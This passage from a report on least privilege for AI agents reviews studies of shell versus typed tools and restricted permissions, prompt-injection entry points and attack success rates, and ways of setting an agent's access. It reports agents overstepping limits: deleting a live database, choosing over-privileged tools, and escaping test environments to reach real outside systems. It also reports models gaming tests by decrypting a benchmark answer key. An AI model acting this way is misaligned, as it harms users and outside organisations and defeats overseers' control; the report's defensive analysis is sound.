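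In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) changed little besides the interface. They ran two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on 93 computing tasks and 100 tasks that involved changing existing software. Each agent worked with its usual tools, with a shell and some tools for reading files, or with a single tool that ran Python and shell code. All three arrangements let the agents run any code, and the researchers turned off the agents' own sandboxes and approval prompts.

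Restricting the agents to the single tool changed the share of tasks they solved by less than three percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Compared with the cheapest alternative, the single tool cut Claude Code's costs by 24.6% on computing tasks and Codex's by 19.9% on software changes. It seemed to raise Claude Code's costs on software changes by 14.4%, though that could be chance. One weakness is that Codex's editing tool can't be switched off, so the researchers had to ask Codex not to use it, and Codex rarely used it after that.

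The interface may have mattered more for older models. Yang and colleagues recall that in 2024 the developers of SWE-agent, a coding agent, found that purpose-built tools beat a plain shell by 10.7 points on a benchmark of software fixes. A later agent that used only bash solved more than 74% of a human-checked subset of that benchmark.

The comparisons differ in how much authority they changed along with the interface:

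| Comparison | Change in interface | Change in authority |
|---|---|---|
| Mak and colleagues, TheAgentCompany | Typed tools to a shell | The shell reached more functions of the same services |
| Mak and colleagues, APEX-Agents | Typed tools to a shell | The agent could run programs in the workspace, within limits |
| Mak and colleagues, both benchmarks | Typed tools to programmatic tool calling | None, if the restriction on the code holds |
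| Goyal | SQL to a shell | The agent had the same data in another form |
| ZenML, on d0 | 18 tools to a shell and SQL | The agent gained a shell in a sandbox and kept SQL |
| Jia and colleagues | Screen to screen and typed tools | Probably little, since the agent already controlled the desktop |
| Jang and colleagues | Screen to screen and shell | The agent gained more direct access to the same desktop |
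| Yang and colleagues | Usual coding tools to one code tool | Little or none |

Success rates differed by only a few points where the agent's authority stayed about the same, as in the study by Yang and colleagues and in the comparison of typed tools with programmatic tool calling. The shell's lead was several times larger on TheAgentCompany, where the shell also let the agent reach more. The extra authority may not explain that lead, because Goyal found a large difference between SQL and a shell over the same data, which suggests that the interface alone can matter a great deal.

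Another possible explanation for the shell's lead on TheAgentCompany is less worrying: a shell lets an agent compute freely, for instance by writing a program to convert a file or compare two lists. This adds little authority in an isolated sandbox, whereas access to more functions of the company's services adds a lot. To separate the two effects, researchers could give an agent the typed catalogue and a shell with no network connection, so that it could run any computation but act on the services only through the catalogue. If it scored as well as an agent with an ordinary shell, a deployer could get most of the benefit without the extra access. Mak and colleagues tested a combined interface, but its shell could reach the services directly, so their results don't separate the two effects.

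In APEX-Agents, agents did slightly better with a shell than with typed tools, even though the shell restricted their access to files, limited what they could run, and removed environment variables, the settings in which programs often keep passwords and keys. This gives some reason for optimism, because the shell's lead didn't depend on unrestricted access to a computer.

### The same shell with less access

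The more useful experiment for least privilege keeps the shell and varies what the agent can do with it. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, did this for network access, writing to files and administrator rights. The researchers, at a company called Accomplish AI, tested 12 combinations of a model and a harness on the 89 command-line tasks of a benchmark called Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each agent attempted every task three times at each of three levels:

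- **Open:** the agent had administrator rights, could write to any file and could contact any address.
- **Ordinary user:** the agent lost its administrator rights but kept the rest.
- **Strict:** the agent could also contact only 205 approved internet domains and write only in its workspace and a few other directories, with further locks on its privileges.

The limits applied to every program an agent started, unlike a policy that checks individual tool calls. Nobody told the agents about the limits, so an agent learned of one only when a command failed with an ordinary error message.

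At the strict level, all 12 agents solved fewer tasks and cost more to run. The drop in the share of tasks solved ranged from 7.1 percentage points for xAI's Grok 4.5 to 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5. Grok 4.5 had the largest rise in cost, at 167%. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest, at 16%, but its share of tasks solved fell by 18.0 points.

Some of this loss was unavoidable because the chosen rules made seven tasks impossible. Six of those tasks required the agent to put something in a directory that it could no longer change. In the notation of the bug-fix example, the rules had removed part of N, the access that the task needs, whereas least privilege would leave all of N in place.

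On the 82 tasks that were still possible, the average success rate was 72.5% at the open level, 66.9% for an ordinary user and 65.1% at the strict level. Most of the drop came from removing administrator rights. The network and file limits and the extra locks on privileges lowered the rate by only another 1.8 points.

The remaining loss fell mainly on tasks where the usual method no longer worked. Davidovich and colleagues ran the benchmark's own solutions under the strict rules and found that 50 still succeeded. The agents' success rate on those tasks fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. The researchers had to write new solutions that complied with the rules for the other 32 tasks, where the agents' success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A deployer with a set of typical tasks could run the same check before choosing an agent, to find out which kinds of work a policy is likely to disrupt.

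Some failures came from conventions about where files belong. One task asked for a working copy of SQLite, a database program. Agents built it in their workspace, but the benchmark checked only a system directory, so every attempt scored zero. When Davidovich and colleagues changed the test to check the workspace too, 80.6% of the attempts passed, compared with 97.2% at the open level.

The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks at the open and strict levels. The median cost roughly tripled at the strict level on both tasks, mostly because the agent tried to get around the limits by rebuilding blocked software from source code or looking for substitute data. It succeeded as often as before on one task, but its success rate fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Across the whole experiment, agents seldom gave up early and more often ran out of time or finished with a wrong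 answer.

That behaviour suggests some easy improvements. A deployer could tell the agent about the limits at the start, or install the software it's likely to need. Davidovich and colleagues tested neither, so their results probably overstate how much the same limits would hinder an agent in a well-prepared environment.

Davidovich and colleagues' strict level applied the same rules to every task, whereas least privilege would fit the rules to each one. The rules were too tight for seven tasks and looser than necessary for many others. An agent fixing a text file could still contact 205 domains, including sites where it could upload data, and could read any file an ordinary user could. Rules fitted to each task might reduce performance less while removing more excess authority. Davidovich and colleagues measured only the rules' effect on performance and did not test how well the rules would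 stop an attack.

They didn't vary the agent's access to private files or credentials either, although that access is the main danger on a developer's laptop. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) evaluates a system that determines an agent's permissions when someone assigns the task, and withholds credentials the task doesn't need. It concludes that least privilege is feasible for individual tasks, and argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable it is.

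Researchers could combine these approaches to test directly whether agents need the user's own computer. They could use a simulated personal desktop like Michael Scott's and keep the model, the shell and the installed software the same across three conditions. In the first, the agent could read every file and use every logged-in account. In the second, it would have only the files and accounts that people had used to solve the task. In the third, it would start with that smaller set and could ask for more.

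The tasks should include some where the agent can discover what it needs only as it works, such as finding out what a company agreed with a supplier. If agents did equally well with the smaller set, they would not need the rest of the computer. If they did worse but recovered when they could ask for more, there would be little reason to give them full access from the start, and the number of requests would show how much work the limits made for the user.

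## How general access increases the harm an agent can do

The experiments on restricted shells measured how much limits reduce the work an agent can do. To judge whether that loss is acceptable, a deployer also needs to know how much harm the limits prevent. General access increases the possible harm because it opens more places where an attacker's text can enter, and because it gives an agent more to damage or leak when an attacker misleads it or it makes a mistake.

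A rough formula keeps these parts separate:

expected harm from attacks = n × p × D

Here n is the number of times the agent reads text that contains an attack, p is the chance that the attack succeeds on any one reading, and D is the average damage from a successful attack. Broader access mainly raises n and D, while better training and filters mainly lower p. Most benchmarks measure only p. Anthropic divides the risk in a similar way and says that p has fallen steadily, while the potential damage keeps growing as models improve and get more access.

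### More places for hostile text

An agent that can only read and answer customer emails has one obvious entry point for an attack, while an agent that uses a whole computer has many more, because other people wrote much of what it reads as it works. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents that act only through a shell, on 40 tasks such as fixing or deploying software. They planted instructions in file names, file contents, configuration files, archives and terminal output. Terminal output is one of the main advantages of a shell, but attackers can exploit it because an agent has to read it to check its own work.

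Some entry points are much more dangerous than others. In *LivePI* (2026), attacks through group chats worked against every model tested. Attacks through links to code repositories succeeded in all four attempts against four of the five models, and in two of four against Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks by email succeeded 2% to 20% of the time. Four attempts per model is a very small sample, but the spread suggests that connecting an agent to one more source can greatly change its risk.

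An agent that can write files may also let an attack outlast the session in which it happens. Many agents keep notes and standing instructions in files that the harness loads at the start of each session. Anthropic warns that if an injection is saved in one of these files, the agent reads it again every time it starts.

But a shell doesn't seem to make a model easier to fool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents with typed tools, 3.13% against agents that controlled a screen and 2.51% against coding agents. The scenarios differed, so these figures can't rank the interfaces, but they don't support the idea that typed tools lower p. The security case for narrower access depends on n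 and D.

### More things within reach

A user may not know how much an agent can reach. Willison asked Claude Code to find out why a web page had an unwanted scrollbar, suggested that it look at the project's dependencies, and walked away. A few minutes later, the agent opened the page in Willison's regular Firefox browser, though Willison hadn't told it to use browser automation. The agent did no harm, but people's regular browsers are usually logged in to many sites.

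A general tool can also defeat a limit on a narrower one. Willison (2026) describes a demonstration against Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Its file-reading functions could not open certain files, including one that held cloud credentials. The agent, which was following instructions hidden in a web page, read the credentials file through the shell instead. Google had restricted the functions but not the account that the shell ran under.

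Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, studied 11 attacks on real agents and identified the security principles that each one violated. Attacks on Microsoft Copilot and on the coding agents Devin, Cursor and Claude Code violated least privilege, among other principles. A larger number of the attacks involved a failure to control where information could flow. An agent may have good reasons to read a private file and to send a message, but it causes harm when it puts the file's contents into the message.

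### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three features that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data away

If an agent can access private data, read text from outsiders, and send data elsewhere, an attacker can give it text that tells it to collect the data and send it out. Removing any one of these three abilities prevents this kind of theft.

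Outside communication includes more than messages to strangers. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, and those emails could contain images that loaded from other websites. The request for an image could carry a link to the user's private files. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the agent had permission to write only to its user but had authority to send data to an attacker.

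A general computer has all three features by default, unless someone removes one. On the laptop in the bug-fix example, the developer's email and cloud keys are private data, the customer's bug report is untrusted content, and the network connection can carry data out.

Typed tools can also combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison describes a GitHub connector that could read public reports written by anyone, open private projects and publish changes. In another case, a PDF contained instructions for Notion's agent to collect a list of clients, and the agent could send the list out because its search tool accepted web addresses. But a deployer who gives an agent a fixed set of tools can check each one for these three features before the agent runs. If the agent has a shell, the deployer has to restrict the computer itself, because nobody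 can review every program the agent might write.

Willison thinks the outside connection is usually the easiest of the three to restrict without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT restricts it by applying fixed rules to outgoing requests instead of having a model judge each one. Planted text can still distort an answer, and an attacker can sometimes get data out through a permitted address, as happened in a leak through Anthropic's own Files API.

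The trifecta describes theft, but an attacker may want to destroy or alter something instead. An attacker can get an agent to delete a project or write a flaw into it if the agent reads untrusted content and can change files, even if the agent has no network access.

### How often attacks succeed

In May 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws. Attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and about 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts in which the attacker could learn from earlier failures.

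Results for other models and settings vary widely. The table adds figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from The Decoder, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

| Model and setting | Single attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Gray Swan benchmark | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 |
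| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, screen control without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, screen control with safeguards | – | 57.1% after 200 |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test of indirect attacks | – | 5.5% after 15 |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan test of indirect attacks | – | 2.0% after 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks | 3.77% | – |

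The tests differ too much to show which company's models are safest. Comparing the two settings for Opus 4.6 is more informative, because attacks always failed in one and usually succeeded in the other. A deployer therefore can't apply a figure from a coding test to an agent that controls a desktop.

*INFUSE*, the newest of these benchmarks, from October 2026, found higher rates. Across 26,220 attacks on 19 undefended models, another model judged an average of 19.6% successful. Automatic checks for evidence such as altered files put the average at 15.4%. Many of the models were old or small, but the judged rate was still 26.3% for GPT-5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, only because a spending cap cut its runs short.

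GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a required step of the task and carried it out along with the user's request. It finished the requested work in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who checked only whether the software worked would often have seen nothing wrong.

Commercial products may resist attacks better than these averages suggest. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks on the same models running inside Claude Code or Codex, 22.4% worked again. Some of that drop may be due to chance, since an attack that works once can fail on a second try in the same harness. On a set of tasks where agents were especially vulnerable, adding explicit warnings about injection to the prompt cut the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%.

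The measured success rate of attacks also depends on the attacker. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find attacks and tested it against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, while human attackers had succeeded in 13%.

Scoring errors can be just as large. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reports a scoring program that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the attacker's target tool, even harmlessly, which gave a success rate of 21.7% when the true rate was 1.2%. Another fault removed 91% of the attacks before the agent could read them, but they still counted as attempts, which could make an agent look much safer than it was.

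Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the best results for current products. In auto mode, software scans what the agent reads for planted instructions, and a separate classifier checks the agent's actions before they run. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, and an average of 0.09% succeeded without these safeguards. Attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex succeeded 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic review and 19.03% of the time with full access.

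All 720 attempts failed, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If the attempts were independent, a true rate of 0.42% would produce no successes 5% of the time. If all ten runs of a scenario tended to turn out the same way, the test would be closer to 72 independent attempts, and the corresponding rate would be 4.1%. A real attacker might also do better because they could tune the attacks against the model in use, whereas Trajectory Labs tuned them against an older model, Opus 4.7.

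Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that, within weeks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found a way past auto mode with Opus 5. Rehberger's attacks worked in three or four of every five runs, according to Crosley in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. There were too few runs to reliably estimate how often the attacks would work in general, but they show that the attacks can work.

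Success rates for attacks that strangers plant in text are also a poor guide to attacks that arrive through the user. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude sent out the employee's credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented this, either by blocking the outgoing message or by keeping the credentials where Claude couldn't read them.

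The exercise also nearly exposed the company's internal agents to the working prompt. Staff had shared the prompt in Slack to discuss it before someone pointed out that some of those agents read Slack. Anthropic then added a marker to the conversation to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

### What a 0.1% rate means over 1,000 exposures

A rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but an agent may face many attacks. If each exposure has the same chance p of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success in n exposures is

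1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent is exposed to 1,000 independent attacks and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the chance that they all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63%, and it passes 50% after 693 attacks. If a better model cut the success rate per attack to 0.01%, the chance over 1,000 attacks would fall to 9.5%, but it would return to 63% if the number of attacks also rose tenfold.

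The calculation makes three assumptions:

- Every exposure contains an attack about as good as those in the benchmark. Ordinary documents don't count. If one document in 10,000 contained such an attack, an agent would have to read about ten million documents to meet 1,000 of them.
- The rate is the same in use as in the test. In the competition, attackers could see the agent's conversation before writing their text, which real attackers usually can't. On the other hand, they had only one turn in which to succeed.
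- One outcome has no bearing on the next.

The published figures suggest that attempts are not independent. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 9.5%, but Anthropic reported 5% to 6%. Rounding could explain that gap, since the true rate per attempt may be nearer 0.06%. It can't explain the results for Opus 4.6 with screen control. At 17.8% per attempt, independent attempts would almost certainly succeed within 25 tries, but the measured rate after 200 was 78.6%. Some situations are probably easy to attack and others are very hard, so repeated attempts at a hard one keep failing.

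If attacks succeed 0.1% of the time on average, 1,000 attempts produce one success on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. Dependence changes how the successes are distributed. Suppose an attacker sends the same text to 1,000 identical agents, and there is a 0.1% chance that it works on all of them and a 99.9% chance that it works on none. For a company that runs many copies of one model, a small chance that every copy fails at once could be worse than a larger chance of a single failure.

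Attackers can also discard the texts that fail and reuse the ones that work. In the competition, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate per attempt, at 0.5%, yet attackers eventually succeeded against it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues tried 44 of these successful attacks on other models, and between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model.

Willison calls even 99% protection a failing grade in security. He was objecting to an article in *The Economist* that compared AI developers with Victorian engineers, who overbuilt their bridges because they couldn't trust the iron. A safety margin works well against random weakness in a material, but less well against someone searching for the weakest point.

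### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also do damage while trying to follow its instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database after he told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company moved to separate development databases from live ones. This separation applies least privilege, because an agent developing an application rarely needs to change live data.

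The same month, a user of Google's Gemini CLI asked it to move some files into a new folder. The agent failed to create the folder but carried on as if it had, and overwrote files as it moved them. Least privilege alone would not have prevented this, because the task required permission to move those files. A backup would have limited the damage.

Anthropic has looked for similar harm in real use of Claude Code. It had a model review sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and grade how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Unrequested harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database occurred in 6.3% of sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so the rates in ordinary use are presumably much lower. Users also chose their own mode, so other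 differences between them may explain part of the gap.

Anthropic gives three examples from its own offices in which auto mode stopped Claude in time:

- When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, Claude tried to stop programs across about 2,000 groups of running software, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.
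- Asked to set up read-only access to billing records, Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

In the last example, the agent would have violated least privilege on someone else's behalf, and the excess access would have remained after its own task ended.

More serious cases came from tests of models' hacking skills. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts that on July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and accessed live systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In August, a *Brief independent investigation* by METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn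 how the test was scored.

Anthropic then searched its own test records and found three cases where a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. By September it had disclosed a fourth. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

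These incidents show how easily people can misjudge an agent's authority. The testers believed that the agents could affect only a test environment, but the harm fell on outside organisations that had not agreed to take any risk. The agents had instructions to attack computers, so the incidents don't indicate how often an office assistant would do the same.

### Better models and wider reach

The main argument for accepting broad access is that models are becoming more reliable, and the evidence for this is good. Besides the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra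 did so in none.

A test based on a known incident can show that a developer has fixed that kind of failure, but it can't rule out failures that nobody has thought of. More able models may be better at finding them. Anthropic says its weaker models made more obvious errors, while stronger ones are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody wrote down. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognised a benchmark and decrypted its answer key. Although Astra behaved better, OpenAI also adopted stricter isolation for its internal work with Astra and similar models.

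Greater reliability also encourages people to grant more access. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. This can be sensible, since its developers get more done and a company also loses something by not using agents. But the added access offsets some of the safety gained from the better model. On Gray Swan's test, Opus 5 cut the attack success rate after 15 attempts from 5.5% to 2.0%. If the same ratio held in practice, expected harm from attacks would fall only if n × D grew by a factor of less than 2.75.

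The average loss from an agent's failures can be low even when one possible failure would ruin the organisation. A company might accept a small chance of losing an afternoon's work many times a year, but refuse to take the same chance even once with its customer records. Reducing the probability of failure makes such a loss rarer but no smaller, while removing the agent's access to the records prevents the agent from losing them.

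The trade-off between usefulness and risk depends on whether a task needs the access. An agent fixing a bug has no use for the company's cloud keys, so removing them reduces the possible damage without hindering the work, however reliable the model is. A research agent can't do its task without reading web pages written by strangers, so the deployer has to weigh the value of the research against the risk that a page will trick the agent. The deployer may accept that risk if the model is harder to fool.

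## Who decides what a task needs

Withholding cloud keys from a bug-fixing agent is an easy decision, but most decisions about access are less obvious. Somebody has to work out N, the access that the task needs. An over-grant gives the agent access outside N, which increases the possible damage. An under-grant withholds part of N, so the agent fails, stops to ask, or looks for a way around the limit.

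For ordinary software, the developer decides what permissions the program needs. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of Android phones, where an app's developer chooses permissions from a list, the user sees them when installing the app, and an analyst can examine the code to check that the app needs them. An agent has no such developer, and there is no fixed program to examine because the model chooses its steps as it works. Often the only statement of purpose is the user's request.

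Suppose a user of GitLab, a service for hosting code and tracking work on it, tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The tightest policy would let the agent open that issue, write in its comment box, and do nothing else in GitLab or the browser. Nobody could have written this policy before the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs the comment box, but it may discover that issue 745 depends on another issue, which a good summary should cover. If the harness works out a new policy at this point, it does so while the conversation contains text from strangers, who may have written it to gain more access. Clearing the conversation first would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

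Even a request about five files can be ambiguous. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 500 harmless requests, describes a user who casually asks an agent to clean up a directory. The directory holds two project files, two junk files and an old backup named `.env.old`. A cautious agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest, but an overeager one also deletes the backup, which was the only copy of the credentials for the live system. The agent needed permission to delete files in that directory, so a policy covering the whole directory would have allowed the mistake.

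*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, lists five levels at which someone has to set limits: which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs a given tool, what the agent may use that tool on, how much data the tool returns, and what the agent passes on to any helper agents. In the clean-up example, only a limit on individual files would have saved the backup.

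Researchers who score agents face the same ambiguity. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) flagged 421 unauthorised changes by agents, of which only 170 were visible outside the system. The overall violation rate was 15.2% under the paper's default rules, but 13.3% when permission to make one change to a record covered any other change to it. Models differed widely under either rule, so the ambiguity matters less for ranking models than for deciding what a particular agent may do.

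### How well people do it

People seldom achieve least privilege for ordinary software either. GitHub workflows, for example, are scripts that run automatically when something happens in a project, such as testing a change when someone proposes it. In *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (2022), Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 projects and found that 99.8% had more access than they should, because they could change the project's contents as well as read them.

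Koishybayev and colleagues reason that most such automation only needs to read the code and publish the result. A workflow that saves its own changes to the project does need write access, so 99.8% probably overstates the excess somewhat. The main cause was GitHub's default at the time, which gave every workflow write access, even one triggered by a comment. On GitLab's equivalent service, developers had to create a key and supply it to a workflow to give it write access to the code. The figure therefore reflects a broad default that almost nobody changed, and is weak evidence of how well people judge permissions when they try.

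The excess mattered because in 23.7% of the workflows, a stranger could propose a change to the project and have the workflow run code from that change.

Cloud permissions also often go unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which people and programs used only 1% of the permissions they held. Some unused permissions are for emergencies, but that can hardly explain why 99% of permissions went unused. An automatic method for choosing permissions could make many mistakes and still improve on current practice, but it would have to be more accurate to keep agents working without interruption.

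### Asking the user

Users know best what they want, so Claude Code originally left the decision to them. It could read files freely but needed their approval to change a file, run a shell command or use the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew, a problem called approval fatigue.

If 93% of the requests were reasonable, careful users would have approved the same share, so the 93% figure doesn't prove that users were careless. A better test would measure how often users approve requests they should refuse.

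Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They mostly step in when something looks wrong rather than deciding in advance. This saves time and suits work that the user can undo, but it is a poor way to prevent an agent from deleting the only copy of a file or sending out a password, because the harm is done before the user can react. Anthropic adds that problems become harder to spot as agents write more ambitious commands and users run several agents at once.

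Some users can't judge the request at all. A developer might recognise `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;` as a command that deletes every file ending in ".tmp" in a folder and its subfolders, but most office workers would not. Anthropic therefore set a fixed boundary for Cowork, its product for general office work, instead of relying on users to approve commands.

Asking the user can still help if the agent does it at the right moment. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four models in three harnesses on 286 tasks, each with a written statement of what the user had authorised. Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. This happened more often under the ordinary pressures of a task than under prompt injection, and giving agents more time to reason had no consistent effect. Agents that asked the user before finishing were less likely to overstep,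 though this may be because more cautious agents are the ones that ask. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that models doing a task ask for permission less often than their own judgements of the same situation imply they should.

### Approving actions automatically

In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier that checks actions replaces most of these prompts. Anthropic reports that it catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026), Anthropic based this estimate on a selected set of 52 overeager actions, so the classifier missed about nine. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

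An outside stress test in April 2026 had much worse results. As Tu and Tu summarise it, the classifier missed as many as 81% of the actions it should have stopped, and 36.8% of actions were of kinds it never examined. An agent that can't run a command may get the same result by editing a file, and a check on commands alone will miss the edit. Anthropic has since updated the product. The later test in which auto mode stopped all 720 attacks measured resistance to outsiders' instructions, not restraint in following the user's.

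A classifier of this kind decides whether one action fits the request, when it can already see the file or address involved. This is easier than listing everything a task needs, and it handles steps that nobody foresaw. But the agent holds all its access the whole time, so every mistake by the classifier exposes all of that access.

### Asking a model to write the policy

A model could instead list the access a task needs before the work starts. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026) tests this with AuthBench, a set of 120 realistic command-line tasks. Given the instruction and the computer's environment, the model writes a policy listing which files the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task. Automatic checks then test whether an agent can finish the task under the policy and whether an attack succeeds.

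Leading models left out files that the task required and granted access to sensitive files that it did not. Telling a model to be stricter would reduce unnecessary access but probably make it leave out more files that the task needs, and telling it to be generous would do the reverse. According to Pulse Augur, a site that summarises AI research, the study's remedy is to have the model first write a broad policy that should be sufficient, then go through it again to remove what isn't needed. This improved task success and reduced the security risk.

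The permissions a task needs can also depend on which agent does it. One agent may find a setting by reading a file, while another runs a program that prints it, so a policy written for one method will block an agent that uses the other. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, notes that AuthBench's creators recognised this dependence on the agent and concluded that the instruction alone does not determine the permission boundary.

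### Choosing the less powerful tool

An agent with several permitted tools can choose one that is more powerful than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 544 scenarios to measure this. Each scenario offers six tools, any of which can complete the task alone. Three work through normal channels, and three have broader access or bypass a safeguard. To change an employee's manager, for example, the agent could use the personnel system, which checks the change and notifies the people affected, or write directly to the company database.

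The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance. The agent has five turns. It fails the test if it uses a powerful tool before it has tried every ordinary one.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most cases followed errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in only five scenarios, but did so in 13 more after trying one ordinary tool and in another 35 after trying two. Models were more likely to take administrator rights or skip a safety check than to make a change that affected more people than necessary.

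Yang and colleagues trained a model called Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests. Its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A request to update a personnel record isn't harmful, so the model has no reason to refuse it.

Models may make these choices because they lack information about which tools are powerful. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this in October by running the same 544 scenarios on eight models (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, 2026). In some runs, they added a label to each tool's description giving its type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. For instance, the personnel-system tools had costs of 3 or 4, and the tool that wrote directly to the database had a cost of 8. In other runs, they instructed the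 model to use the least access necessary and retry at the same level after an error, or combined this instruction with the labels.

The table shows results for four of the models. In each cell, the first figure is the share of scenarios where the model used a powerful tool too early, and the second is the share it completed without using one.

| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
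| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4%, 18.8% | 19.1%, 21.5% | 9.9%, 39.5% | 2.9%, 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6%, 3.9% | 5.7%, 5.7% | 5.0%, 18.8% | 0.9%, 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7%, 50.9% | 2.4%, 52.4% | 1.5%, 68.9% | 0.0%, 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5%, 11.9% | 1.1%, 14.7% | 0.7%, 30.0% | 0.9%, 20.0% |

Labels greatly reduced early use of powerful tools. Their content made the difference, since labels in the same format that gave each tool's response time didn't reduce it for any model. But the second figures hardly changed. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B with no help tried one ordinary tool, met an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools, met three errors and then used the same powerful tool. Under the original benchmark, this would count as restraint, though a second call to any of the ordinary tools would have worked. With both labels and the instruction,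 the model repeated its first call and succeeded.

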